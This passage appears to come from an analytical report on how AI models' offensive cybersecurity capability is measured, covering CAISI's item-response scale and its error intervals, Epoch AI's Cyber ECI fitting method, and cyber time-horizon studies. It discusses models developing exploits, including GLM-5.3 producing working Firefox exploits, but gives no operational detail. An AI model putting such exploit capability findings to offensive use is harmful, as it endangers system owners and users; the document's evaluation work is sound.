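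Σ σ(θ − δⱼ) = 41 × 0.322 = 13.2

If all 41 tasks were equally hard, Kimi K3's estimated position would be 129 points below their difficulty. CAISI may well estimate the task difficulties and the models' positions together instead of fixing the difficulties first, but adding one model would barely change the difficulties.

Any error in the difficulty ratings of the ExploitBench tasks therefore shifts Kimi K3's estimated position by the full amount. The same error would shift a model with results on all four benchmarks less, because its position would also depend on the other three.

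A prior would also affect Kimi K3 more than the others. For a model whose results put it 300 points above the centre, a prior with a standard deviation of one logit would lower the estimate by about 31 points if the model had attempted 41 tasks, but by only 5 if it had attempted 285.

### Deriving the interval

Suppose for now that a model either solves or fails each task, and that the outcomes of different tasks are independent. A task that the model solves with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved, so the standard deviation of that number is √Σp(1 − p).

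Turning this into an error in ability requires knowing how fast the expected number rises with θ. The slope of the logistic curve happens to be p(1 − p) as well, so a small gain in ability raises the expected number by Σp(1 − p) tasks per logit. Dividing the luck in the total by this slope gives the standard error:

SE(θ) = √Σp(1 − p) / Σp(1 − p) = 1 / √Σp(1 − p)

Statisticians call Σp(1 − p) the test information. For a model with a 30% chance on each task, p(1 − p) is 0.21, so the information from 41 tasks is 8.6. The model should solve about 12 tasks, give or take 3, and each extra success moves its estimate by about 20 points. The standard error is 0.34 logits, or 59 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side, or ±116 points.

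With 285 such tasks, the number in CTF-Archive-Diamond, the interval shrinks to ±44. Halving an interval takes four times as many tasks. On the same assumptions, a model tested on all 406 tasks in the four cyber benchmarks would have an interval of ±37, so Kimi K3's should be about three times as wide.

ExploitBench departs from these assumptions in two ways, which have opposite effects on the width of the interval. Its tasks surely differ in difficulty, which makes the interval wider. If a model had a 90% chance on 13 tasks and a 5% chance on the other 28, it would still score 32%, but nearly every result would be predictable, so the information would fall to 2.5 and the interval would grow to ±215.

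Partial credit makes the interval narrower, because a fractional score varies less than an all-or-nothing score with the same average. If v is the variance of the score on a task, the standard error becomes √Σv / Σp(1 − p). If the standard deviation for each vulnerability is 30 percentage points, as guessed earlier, the interval would be ±76. The ordinary formula, applied to the same fractional scores, would still give ±116.

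The flags on one vulnerability aren't independent, so counting each of the 656 flags as a separate task would overstate how much information they provide. If the average correlation between flags on the same vulnerability is r, 16 of them provide as much information as 16 / (1 + 15r) independent flags, which is fewer than two when r is 0.5.

| Treatment of the 41 vulnerabilities | 95% interval |
|---|---|
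| Solved or not, 30% chance on each | ±116 points |
| Solved or not, 13 easy and 28 hard | ±215 points |
| Partial credit, standard deviation of 30 percentage points | ±76 points |
| 656 flags, all independent | ±29 points |
| 656 flags, correlation of 0.5 within a vulnerability | ±85 points |

(The flag rows assume the same average p(1 − p) of 0.21. Flags that almost every model captures, or almost none, would widen both intervals.)

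UK AISI / CAISI do not state which treatment they used. The 332-point gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest US models is larger than any interval in the table, so it is safe to conclude that Kimi K3 was well behind them. Its 67-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, since most of the intervals are wider than that. The institutes accordingly describe Kimi K3 as performing "significantly below" the frontier models but only "above" GLM-5.2.

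The evidence that Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2 is somewhat stronger than the intervals suggest. Both models faced the same 41 vulnerabilities, so some of the luck in which vulnerabilities the benchmark contains cancels out in the comparison. An analyst with both models' results on each vulnerability could test the difference more precisely. Kimi K3 also finished ahead of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, the simulated network that the institutes used as a second test.

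### Errors that more tasks would not remove

The chart labels Kimi K3's position as overall cyber capability, but the data behind it come only from exploit development in one browser engine. If the model is b points better at that kind of work than at cyber work in general, its estimated position will be b points too high on average. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

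Models seem to differ in this way. In CAISI's July scores, converted directly into odds, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 116 points on ExploitBench and trails it by 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. An estimate of Mythos Preview's position relative to GPT-5.5 from only one of these benchmarks would therefore shift by 155 points if the evaluator chose the other. Opus 4.8 is 19 points behind GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and 163 behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond. But Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is similar on both benchmarks, at 135 and 123 points. Some of this variation is chance, and four models are too few for a good estimate of how large b usually is.

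For illustration, suppose that b has a standard deviation of 60 points across models. Combining this with the 59-point standard error from luck gives √(59² + 60²) = 84 points, which widens the interval for Kimi K3 from ±116 to ±165. With 285 exploit tasks the interval would be ±126, and with an unlimited number still ±118. Even a small set of tasks from another branch of cybersecurity would probably have narrowed the interval more than hundreds of additional browser bugs.

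Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder suggests that such outputs would contain little advanced exploitation, because Anthropic's filters block those requests, and that this could explain why Kimi K3 does worse on cyber tests than on general ones. Even if the accusation is true, Kimi K3's estimated position on the cyber scale isn't necessarily too low, since a model that is equally weak at every kind of cyber work belongs low on that scale. The estimate would be biased only if the filters had weakened Kimi K3's exploit development more than the other skills on the scale, and nobody has published evidence of that.

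The interval also leaves out the effect of how evaluators run the model. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the 21 ExploitBench tasks where Mythos Preview had achieved code execution. All runs had a limit of 2,000 turns but differed in what happened when the model stopped early. The model scored 32.4% if the run ended there, 53.3% if the software told it to continue, and 67.0% if the software also managed the model's notes differently.

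The same model's lowest and highest scores on the same tasks differ by about 250 points. CAISI's setup for GLM-5.2 allowed only 300 messages and already prompted models to continue, so the effect on its ratings is probably smaller.

This matters more because some models gain more than others when runs continue past the first stop. On the full benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash captured slightly more flags than MiMo when runs ended at the first stop (3.07 to 3.02), but fewer when the runs continued (4.90 to 5.39).

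### GLM-5.2's two scores

GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in the joint assessment, three percentage points higher than the 21.4% in the report that CAISI completed on 8 July. The difference is about half a flag per vulnerability.

By convention, a run that achieves arbitrary code execution gets credit for all 16 flags, so a change in that rule could raise a strong model's score. The rule can't have raised GLM-5.2's score of 24.4%, because the model never achieved code execution in the joint assessment.

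A more plausible explanation is that the two scores combine runs differently. Lee and Brumley's headline score counts every flag a model captured in any of three runs, while the public leaderboard, as Epoch AI notes, uses the average across runs. The first method can never give a lower score than the second on the same data.

The decimals are weak evidence of how the scores were calculated. No whole number of flags out of 656 rounds to 21.4%, so if all 16 flags count on every vulnerability, that score must be an average over several runs. But 160 flags give 24.4% and 211 give Kimi K3's 32.2%, so each of those scores could come from a single run, the best of several runs, or an average.

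The scores could also differ for other reasons. CAISI used nudges in the runs it reported, but the joint assessment doesn't state whether its runs included them. The difference could also be due to chance, since repeated runs under identical conditions can produce different scores.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published a comparison in August that repeats the higher number for Kimi K3, 32.2%, and lists GLM-5.2 at 24.4%. Both figures match the joint assessment to the decimal, so Z.ai probably copied them, which makes them weak confirmation at best.

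Converted directly, GLM-5.2's change from 21.4% to 24.4% on ExploitBench equals about 30 points, which reduces Kimi K3's lead from 97 points to 67. GLM-5.2's position on the scale should move by less because it also has a CTF-Archive-Diamond score. It should move by about 15 points if the two benchmarks count equally, and about 4 if every task counts equally. Kimi K3 has only an ExploitBench score, so a change of three percentage points in either direction would move its position by the full amount, about 24 points.

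The cause of the discrepancy in the other model's score also matters for Kimi K3. If the joint assessment used a more generous procedure, and CAISI's fit took the task difficulties from results under the old one, Kimi K3 would have gained about 25 points relative to every model tested earlier without being more capable. Most of that advantage would disappear if the institutes rescored all the models in the same way.

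### No fuller test since

UK AISI wrote in July that it intended to run its wider set of cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed, so the hosting problem should no longer prevent those tests. The joint assessment was updated on 12 August, but Kimi K3's position in it is still based on ExploitBench alone. In early December, NIST's news list for the centre, which its newest items call CAISSI, showed no later assessment of the model.

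The list does include the September assessment of GLM-5.3 that Fasano and colleagues cite. It ranks GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model in cyber, which would put Kimi K3 below it, but the ranking doesn't show how far below. In Z.ai's August comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which converts to a lead of about 160 points over Kimi K3, though this estimate also comes from a single benchmark.

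## Epoch AI's Cyber ECI: a scale built from benchmark averages

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates models' cyber capability on the Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It builds the scale mostly from scores that other organisations have published. A model gets a rating only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two cyber benchmarks, so the single benchmark behind Kimi K3's position in July would not have been enough. Epoch AI can apply this rule because the Cyber ECI draws on many more benchmarks than CAISI's scale.

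### One number per benchmark

Epoch AI's table of results has a column for each benchmark, whereas CAISI's has a column for each task. Each cell in Epoch AI's table holds one model's average score on a benchmark. For example, CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to crash programs with known flaws, has 1,507 tasks, but the table records only each model's average across them.

Using averages lets the index cover more benchmarks, because laboratories often publish averages but rarely release results for each task, and some benchmarks are closed to outsiders. For the first Cyber ECI, in June 2026, Epoch AI gathered scores on about fifteen benchmarks from system cards, leaderboards, papers and charts. No single evaluator could have run all of these benchmarks, which included OpenAI's 15 internal cyber ranges and a private set of web exploits belonging to the security company XBOW.

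Because Cyber ECI uses benchmark averages, it doesn't record which tasks a model solved. Two models may both score 50% on a benchmark, one by solving every web task and no memory-corruption task and the other by doing the opposite, and the fit treats these results as identical. Averages also can't be used to check whether the tasks within a benchmark behave as the statistical model assumes.

The scale also depends on how organisations choose to report their results. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, although the underlying results are the same. UK AISI publishes its capture-the-flag results in four difficulty tiers and its cyber ranges one by one, so its tests entered the June index as six benchmarks, while ExploitGym, with 898 vulnerabilities, entered as one. In practice, AISI's tests have less than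 six times ExploitGym's influence, because leading models have little left to gain on AISI's easiest tiers and their scores there are weak evidence of ability.

### Fitting the curve

The Cyber ECI uses the curve that Ho and colleagues fit to averages, with a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark b and a capability C for each model m:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

A benchmark of similar tasks has a steep curve, and one that mixes trivial tasks with very hard ones has a shallow curve.

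CAISI's model gives a probability for each success or failure, so CAISI can fit it by maximum likelihood. Epoch AI instead looks for the values that make the squared differences between predicted and observed scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on large values:

Σ (predicted − observed)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × [ Σ (α_b² + D_b²) + Σ C_m² ]

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. The divisor is the number of free parameters in the fit, which is one per model plus two per benchmark, minus two because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The penalty is weak. With 100 models and 70 benchmarks, it would change the fitted score of a model like GPT-5 by less than half a percentage point on a typical benchmark in the middle of its range. Its main use is to keep the capability estimate finite for a model with perfect scores.

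Squared error gives the most influence to benchmarks whose scores change most with a small change in capability. Suppose, with invented numbers on the ECI scale, that benchmark P has difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, and benchmark Q has difficulty 160 and slope 0.2. A model scores 70% on P, which by itself implies a capability of 158.5, and 25% on Q, which by itself implies 154.5. The best fit to both scores is about 155.5, much closer to the estimate from Q, the steeper benchmark.

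The fit counts each benchmark average as one observation, regardless of how many tasks it covers. If the true success rate is 50%, luck in the choice of tasks gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks and about 13 percentage points on a set of 15 ranges. The general ECI no longer has this weakness, because the newer Bayesian version described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. The Cyber ECI still uses the older squared-error fit.

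### Two steps, and why the first is needed

The general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so its published difficulties and slopes are of little use for rating cyber ability. Epoch AI therefore works in two steps.

First, it refits the general index with 34 cyber benchmarks added. This joint fit uses a single capability value for each model to account for all its scores, including those in mathematics, programming and cyber. The purpose is to estimate a difficulty and a slope for every cyber benchmark on the same scale as the general ones.

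Second, it holds those difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. This step raises the estimate for models that do better on cyber benchmarks than their other scores suggest, and lowers it for models that do worse.

A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Cyber ECI of 160 therefore performs on cyber benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. Readers can't make this comparison with CAISI's two July charts.

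To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the second step 2,000 times, using 200 versions of the benchmark parameters from the joint fit and, for each version, ten random resamples of the model's own cyber results. Each resample has as many results as the original, but some appear more than once and others not at all. For a model with ten results, any given one is missing from about 35% of the resamples. The interval covers the middle 90% of the estimates, so it is wide for a model whose rating depends on one or two exceptional scores. Resampling can't reveal an error common to all the benchmarks, such as a shared bias toward one kind of hacking.

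### 130, 150 and the size of a point

The fit leaves the unit open as well as the zero, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would give the same predicted scores. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, every other model falls into place in proportion:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

In Ho and colleagues' 2025 fit, for example, the raw estimates were 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.65 for GPT-5 and 2.28 for OpenAI's o1. Those estimates would give o1 an ECI of about 141.

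Epoch AI fixes the scores of the two anchor models by definition, so they have no uncertainty intervals, and any error in measuring them shifts the other models' scores. For example, if the fit placed GPT-5 10% too close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other distances on the scale would be too large, and a model that should score 166 would be reported at 170.

A point on this scale doesn't correspond to a fixed change in odds, because the change depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI gives slopes for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both are general benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. The odds in the table are for the average score, so they don't apply to any particular task.

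| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 1 more ECI point on the odds | × 1.08 | × 1.23 |
| Effect of 10 more points | × 2.2 | × 8.2 |
| Points needed for tenfold odds | 29 | 11 |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |

So the same ten-point lead roughly doubles the odds on one benchmark and multiplies them by eight on the other.

### Why the cyber line can't show whether cyber is moving faster

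Epoch AI warns against comparing how quickly the Cyber ECI and the general ECI rise, because its method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The reason is the joint fit. Suppose the general frontier rises by 20 points a year, and the leading score on a cyber benchmark takes a year to go from 20% to 80%. The fit matches that rise to 20 points of capability, which requires a slope of 0.14. If cyber ability instead improves twice as fast, the same rise takes six months. General capability rises by only 10 points in that time, so the fitted slope is 0.28. When Epoch AI then converts cyber scores back into capability, the steeper slope turns the rise into 10 points in six months, or 20 points a year. Cyber progress appears to run at the general pace in both cases, because the steeper slope offsets the extra speed.

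Pinning Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 has a similar effect, because any scale pinned this way rises by 20 points between those two releases, whichever benchmarks went into it.

A sudden departure from the trend can still show up. If one model's cyber scores jump and its other scores don't, the jump will remain visible because the slopes are estimated from all the other models. The choice of anchors also doesn't affect results in months. Doubling the size of the unit would double both a model's distance from the trend line and the line's yearly rise, so the lead or lag in months would stay the same.

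### Judgements in the data

Before fitting the scale, Epoch AI adjusted benchmark scores to account for tasks that can't be solved. Some CyberGym descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so Epoch AI estimated that 95% of the tasks are solvable and divided CyberGym scores by 0.95. ExploitGym requires models to achieve arbitrary code execution, but some of its vulnerabilities don't permit it. The benchmark's developers privately estimated that 60–70% do, so Epoch AI divided ExploitGym scores by 0.65.

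The correction for ExploitGym is large. In an invented example, one model exploits 200 of the 898 vulnerabilities and another exploits 400.

| Assumed ceiling | 200 exploited | 400 exploited | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 45% | 2.8 |
| 65% | 34% | 69% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 45% | 89% | 10 |

Yet Epoch AI found that its results were not sensitive to the ceiling as long as it was at least 50%. One likely reason is that ExploitGym's slope is fitted after the correction. A lower ceiling spreads the scores out, but the fitted slope also becomes steeper, so the estimated capabilities change much less than the odds.

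The CyberGym ceiling is more doubtful because leading models are close to it. Epoch AI suspects that 95% is too high and that the benchmark is essentially saturated. The instructions don't make clear that a model must use the flaw described, so it can crash the program through a different flaw and get no credit. If the true ceiling were 85%, a score of 83% would be 98% of what is achievable, instead of 87% with a ceiling of 95%.

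The benchmarks also differ in how many attempts a model gets. Most scores in the June index are for single attempts. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which consists of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, counts a success in any of eight. OpenAI runs each of its capture-the-flag challenges 16 times and reports success within twelve attempts, using the best set of runs, and on its cyber ranges it allows 16. If attempts are independent, the extra chances make a big difference:

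| Chance in one attempt | Within 8 attempts | Within 12 | Within 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 46% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 93% | 97% |

This is less of a problem than it looks, because if every model gets 16 attempts on a benchmark, the fit gives that benchmark a lower difficulty. But extra attempts also reward the range of tasks a model can solve at all, rather than how reliably it solves them. For example, a model that always solves the same half of the tasks and a model that solves every task half the time both score 50% with one attempt. With 16 attempts, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%. A scale that pools single-attempt and multi-attempt scores therefore measures a mix of reliability and range.

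Several scores, including AISI's capture-the-flag results and most of those for SCONE-Bench, come from charts because the organisations didn't publish the numbers. Misreading a chart matters more for scores near the top than for those in the middle. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, reading 52% instead of 50% raises the capability implied by that score by half a point, while reading 99% instead of 97% raises it by more than seven. The squared-error fit gives scores near the top little influence, which limits the error in a model's estimated capability if the model has other results.

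Epoch AI had no chart from which to read one important score, Mythos Preview's result on SCONE-Bench, so it assigned 100% based on a published remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. Other choices put the model at a disadvantage. For other models on ExploitBench, Epoch AI used the better result for each vulnerability from runs with and without automatic nudges, but for Mythos Preview it had only the averages on the benchmark's website. It also had to leave out the model's results on Cooling Tower, one of AISI's ranges, because AISI hadn't published the average progress that the index needs. Mythos Preview had fully completed that range in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

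Only one of the June benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. It tests whether models can read reports about attackers and write rules to detect their activity. Nearly all the others test attack skills, especially building exploits. The Cyber ECI therefore mostly measures offensive ability, and being unusually good at protecting systems would raise a model's score only slightly.

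### Mythos Preview, seven months early

Epoch AI published the first Cyber ECI on 11 June 2026, when people were arguing over whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI drew a straight line through progress since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each new model was.

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April version) | 7 | 3 to 13 |
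| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Anthropic gave partners the April version on 7 April. Had the earlier trend continued, a model that good would have arrived in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027.

Both intervals lie above zero, so by this method both models were ahead of schedule. The intervals overlap between three and five months, but the models could still differ, because the two estimates share a trend line and a set of benchmark difficulties, and many of their errors therefore cancel when the models are compared. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

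This gap is visible in the index because Epoch AI lists the weaker early checkpoint separately, as "Mythos Preview (Early)". If the two versions had shared an entry, the early checkpoint's scores, including its CTI-REALM score, would have lowered the rating of the version that partners received.

Saturation had also hidden the gap. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.15 and a difficulty 20 points below GPT-5.5's capability, GPT-5.5 would score 95% and a model 10 points more capable would score 99%. If the difficulty were instead 5 points above GPT-5.5's capability, they would score 32% and 68%. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend comes from large jumps on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench.

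The fit may overestimate the difficulty of the new benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and Ho and colleagues expect their method to overestimate difficulty in that situation. If ExploitGym is easier than estimated, Mythos Preview's rating is too high. The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which wasn't in the June list, CAISI later found GPT-5.5 about 5 percentage points ahead. I would therefore treat the seven months as a finding about exploit development, where the evidence for a jump is strong, and as only a rough guide to overall cyber ability.

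Finding vulnerabilities is a separate skill. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code, so it looked at public records. Across 21 organisations, the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

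Not everyone accepts that there was a jump. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has published remarks arguing that current models' cyber abilities follow a longstanding trendline. UK AISI, using a different measure, found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trends, but it was unsure whether a new, faster trend had begun. Epoch AI's result doesn't settle that question either, because two models above a trendline are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

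### Beside CAISI's scale

| | CAISI's cyber scale, July 2026 | Epoch AI's Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scores on individual tasks | Average scores on whole benchmarks |
| Cyber benchmarks | 4 | 34 added to the general index |
| Test conditions | One agent program and common budgets | Different for each benchmark, sometimes for each laboratory |
| Slope | The same for every task | One for each benchmark |
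| Meaning of a point | 400 points are tenfold odds | Depends on the benchmark |
| Cyber level against general level | Not comparable | Comparable |
| Weights | Not stated | One observation per average, then influence by slope and position |
| Data and fitting method | Formula only | Both published |

CAISI's measurements are cleaner, so differences between models on CAISI's scale are less likely to arise because one laboratory allowed more attempts or used better agent software. Epoch AI pools results obtained under many different conditions, including some from developers, who can choose which scores to publish. For its general index, Epoch AI offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The cyber index uses independent leaderboards and AISI's results, but the June list contains no cyber test that Epoch AI ran.

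On the other hand, a peculiarity of one benchmark matters less among dozens than among four. In the general index, Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and the estimated yearly progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 raw units in 95% of the trials. The median was 0.54, close to the 0.55 estimated from all the benchmarks. Nobody has published the same test for cyber. But Epoch AI has released the processed cyber scores and the formulas, so outsiders could run it, or could remove SCONE-Bench and see how far Mythos Preview's score falls, neither of which they can do with CAISI's July ratings.

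### How far behind open-weight models are

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI used the Cyber ECI to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the lag is counted from Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, closed models reached that score in January or February 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, so the lag would be slightly longer if counted from their release.

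CAISI's results suggest a shorter lag. In July, CAISI rated the older GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, which came out in February. It has since ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cyber, so GLM-5.3 should be at least level with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale, and the lag should be six months at most. On ExploitBench the lag would be even shorter, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, close to the 57.2% of Mythos Preview, which was only four months older. But a model that has nearly caught up in exploiting one browser engine can be further behind across several dozen benchmarks, so the longer estimate is probably the better guide to general cyber ability.

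The two organisations also disagree about whether cyber is a strong or a weak point of open-weight models. CAISI's matches put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber than on the general ECI, where the lag averaged four months, or 8 points, between January and late May 2026. Neither pattern is secure, because the comparisons involve different models and months, and each lag could easily be off by a month or two. Epoch AI adds that open-weight developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, in which case the true lags are longer than the measured ones.

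Six months is in any case a short time for defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

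## Cyber time horizons: difficulty measured in human working time

CAISI and Epoch AI both infer difficulty from the results of AI models, so a rating on either scale means little to someone who doesn't know the other models on it. The main alternative measures difficulty by how long a human expert needs for each task. A model is then rated by its 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the method for software engineering in March 2025, and researchers soon applied it to cybersecurity.

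The hours in a time horizon are the hours a human would need to do the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method does not account for how long the AI model takes. A model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes, but it would still fail half of such tasks.

### Reading the horizon off a curve

METR's original method fits this formula to each model's results:

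ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of solving a task that takes a human t minutes. The constant α is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is the number of logits it loses each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon h the log-odds are zero, so log₂ h = α/β, or h = 2^(α/β). Putting h back into the formula gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β ( log₂ h − log₂ t )

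Apart from the factor β, this is the one-parameter model (1PL), with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The evaluator sets the difficulties beforehand, by timing people on the tasks or having an expert guess how long they take, and estimates only α and β from the AI results.

A hypothetical model with α = 3 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^(3/0.6) = 2⁵, or 32 minutes. An 8-minute task is two doublings shorter, which adds 1.2 logits and gives the model a 77% chance of success. A task of 2 hours 8 minutes is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to 23%. Some evaluators prefer the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five. Odds of 4 to 1 are 1.39 logits, or 2.3 doublings at this slope, so the 80% horizon is about 6.5 minutes.

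Human working times can also link different benchmarks. If an evaluator had expert times for the tasks on both benchmarks in the earlier worked example, they could have placed models X and Z on one axis without using model Y to connect them.

### Six minutes in 2025

In mid-2025 the software engineer Sean Peters tried the time-horizon method on hacking tasks, paying for the runs himself. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) pooled 552 tasks, and Peters described the work as a rough research note.

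| Dataset | Tasks | Human time | Where the times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' challenges) | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates with AI help |
| NYU CTF (university challenges) | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates with AI help |
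| Cybench (professional challenges) | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First solve in the competition |

The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Across seven leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, the horizon doubled about every five months.

The human times were the weak point. Only Cybench had recorded times, and those were for the fastest team, which needs less time than a typical expert. Peters used them as reference points for estimating times for the other competition tasks. When a reader raised the problem, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason why the cyber horizons were about a tenth of METR's one-hour horizon for software. If every human time were five times too short, a true horizon of 30 minutes would appear as six minutes. The doubling time would not change, because every model's horizon would shrink by the same factor.

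The AI data were also limited. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 25 tool calls on the harder challenges. The small o4-mini did better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed mostly to chance. Models searched the web for published solutions several times before Peters restricted network access.

### Lyptus Research: three hours, or ten

Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that two grants paid for a move into AI safety research and led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus's 2026 study of cyber time horizons replaced the 2025 figures. Peters (2025) had described planned improvements in *Extending cyber task horizons*, including several runs per task, time estimates from a security professional, and long tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities, because the long tasks in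 the first study had all been competition puzzles.

The new study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of a little over three hours with two million tokens per task. The report quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452* calls this "roughly half a working day of professional offensive security work". Open-weight models trailed by 5.7 months, which is between the four-month lag that CAISI's matches imply for GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

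The time horizon rose thirtyfold between the two studies, from six minutes to three hours, but their leading models are only eight to ten months apart. At one doubling every 5.7 months, progress over that time explains a factor of about three. The remaining factor of ten must come mostly from the measurement, because the later study used longer human times and gave the models larger budgets. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the later study, lists InterCode-CTF tasks at 4.5 to 41 minutes, where Peters had estimated 10 seconds to 10 minutes. The two horizons therefore shouldn't be plotted on one trend line.

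The doubling time since 2019 also lengthened, from 5 months to 9.8 months. Errors in human time change the trend unless they are off by the same factor at every task length, and these probably weren't. Peters's tasks ranged from 1 second to 25 hours, or about 16 doublings. In the unofficial summary, they range from 5 seconds to 6.8 hours, or about 12 doublings. Progress looks slower when the same models span fewer doublings, which could explain part of the change.

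A model's measured time horizon also depends on its token budget. With ten million tokens instead of two million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to ten months of progress at the recent pace. The exact size of that increase is doubtful. According to the summary, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so part of the gain comes from chance successes on a second attempt. And if the longest task takes 6.8 hours, the 10.5-hour horizon is an extrapolation that assumes the curve keeps its shape beyond the tasks tested. There is little doubt that larger budgets raise horizons, since UK AISI also found a meaningful increase.

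### AISI and the six longest tasks

AISI reports 80% horizons for its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. For example, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks like these that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It doesn't state how many tasks it used to estimate the horizons, though it used 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, for its July comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models.

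In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range indicates that no single model accounts for the trend, but it isn't a confidence interval, and it can't reveal errors in the human times, which are used for every model. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period.

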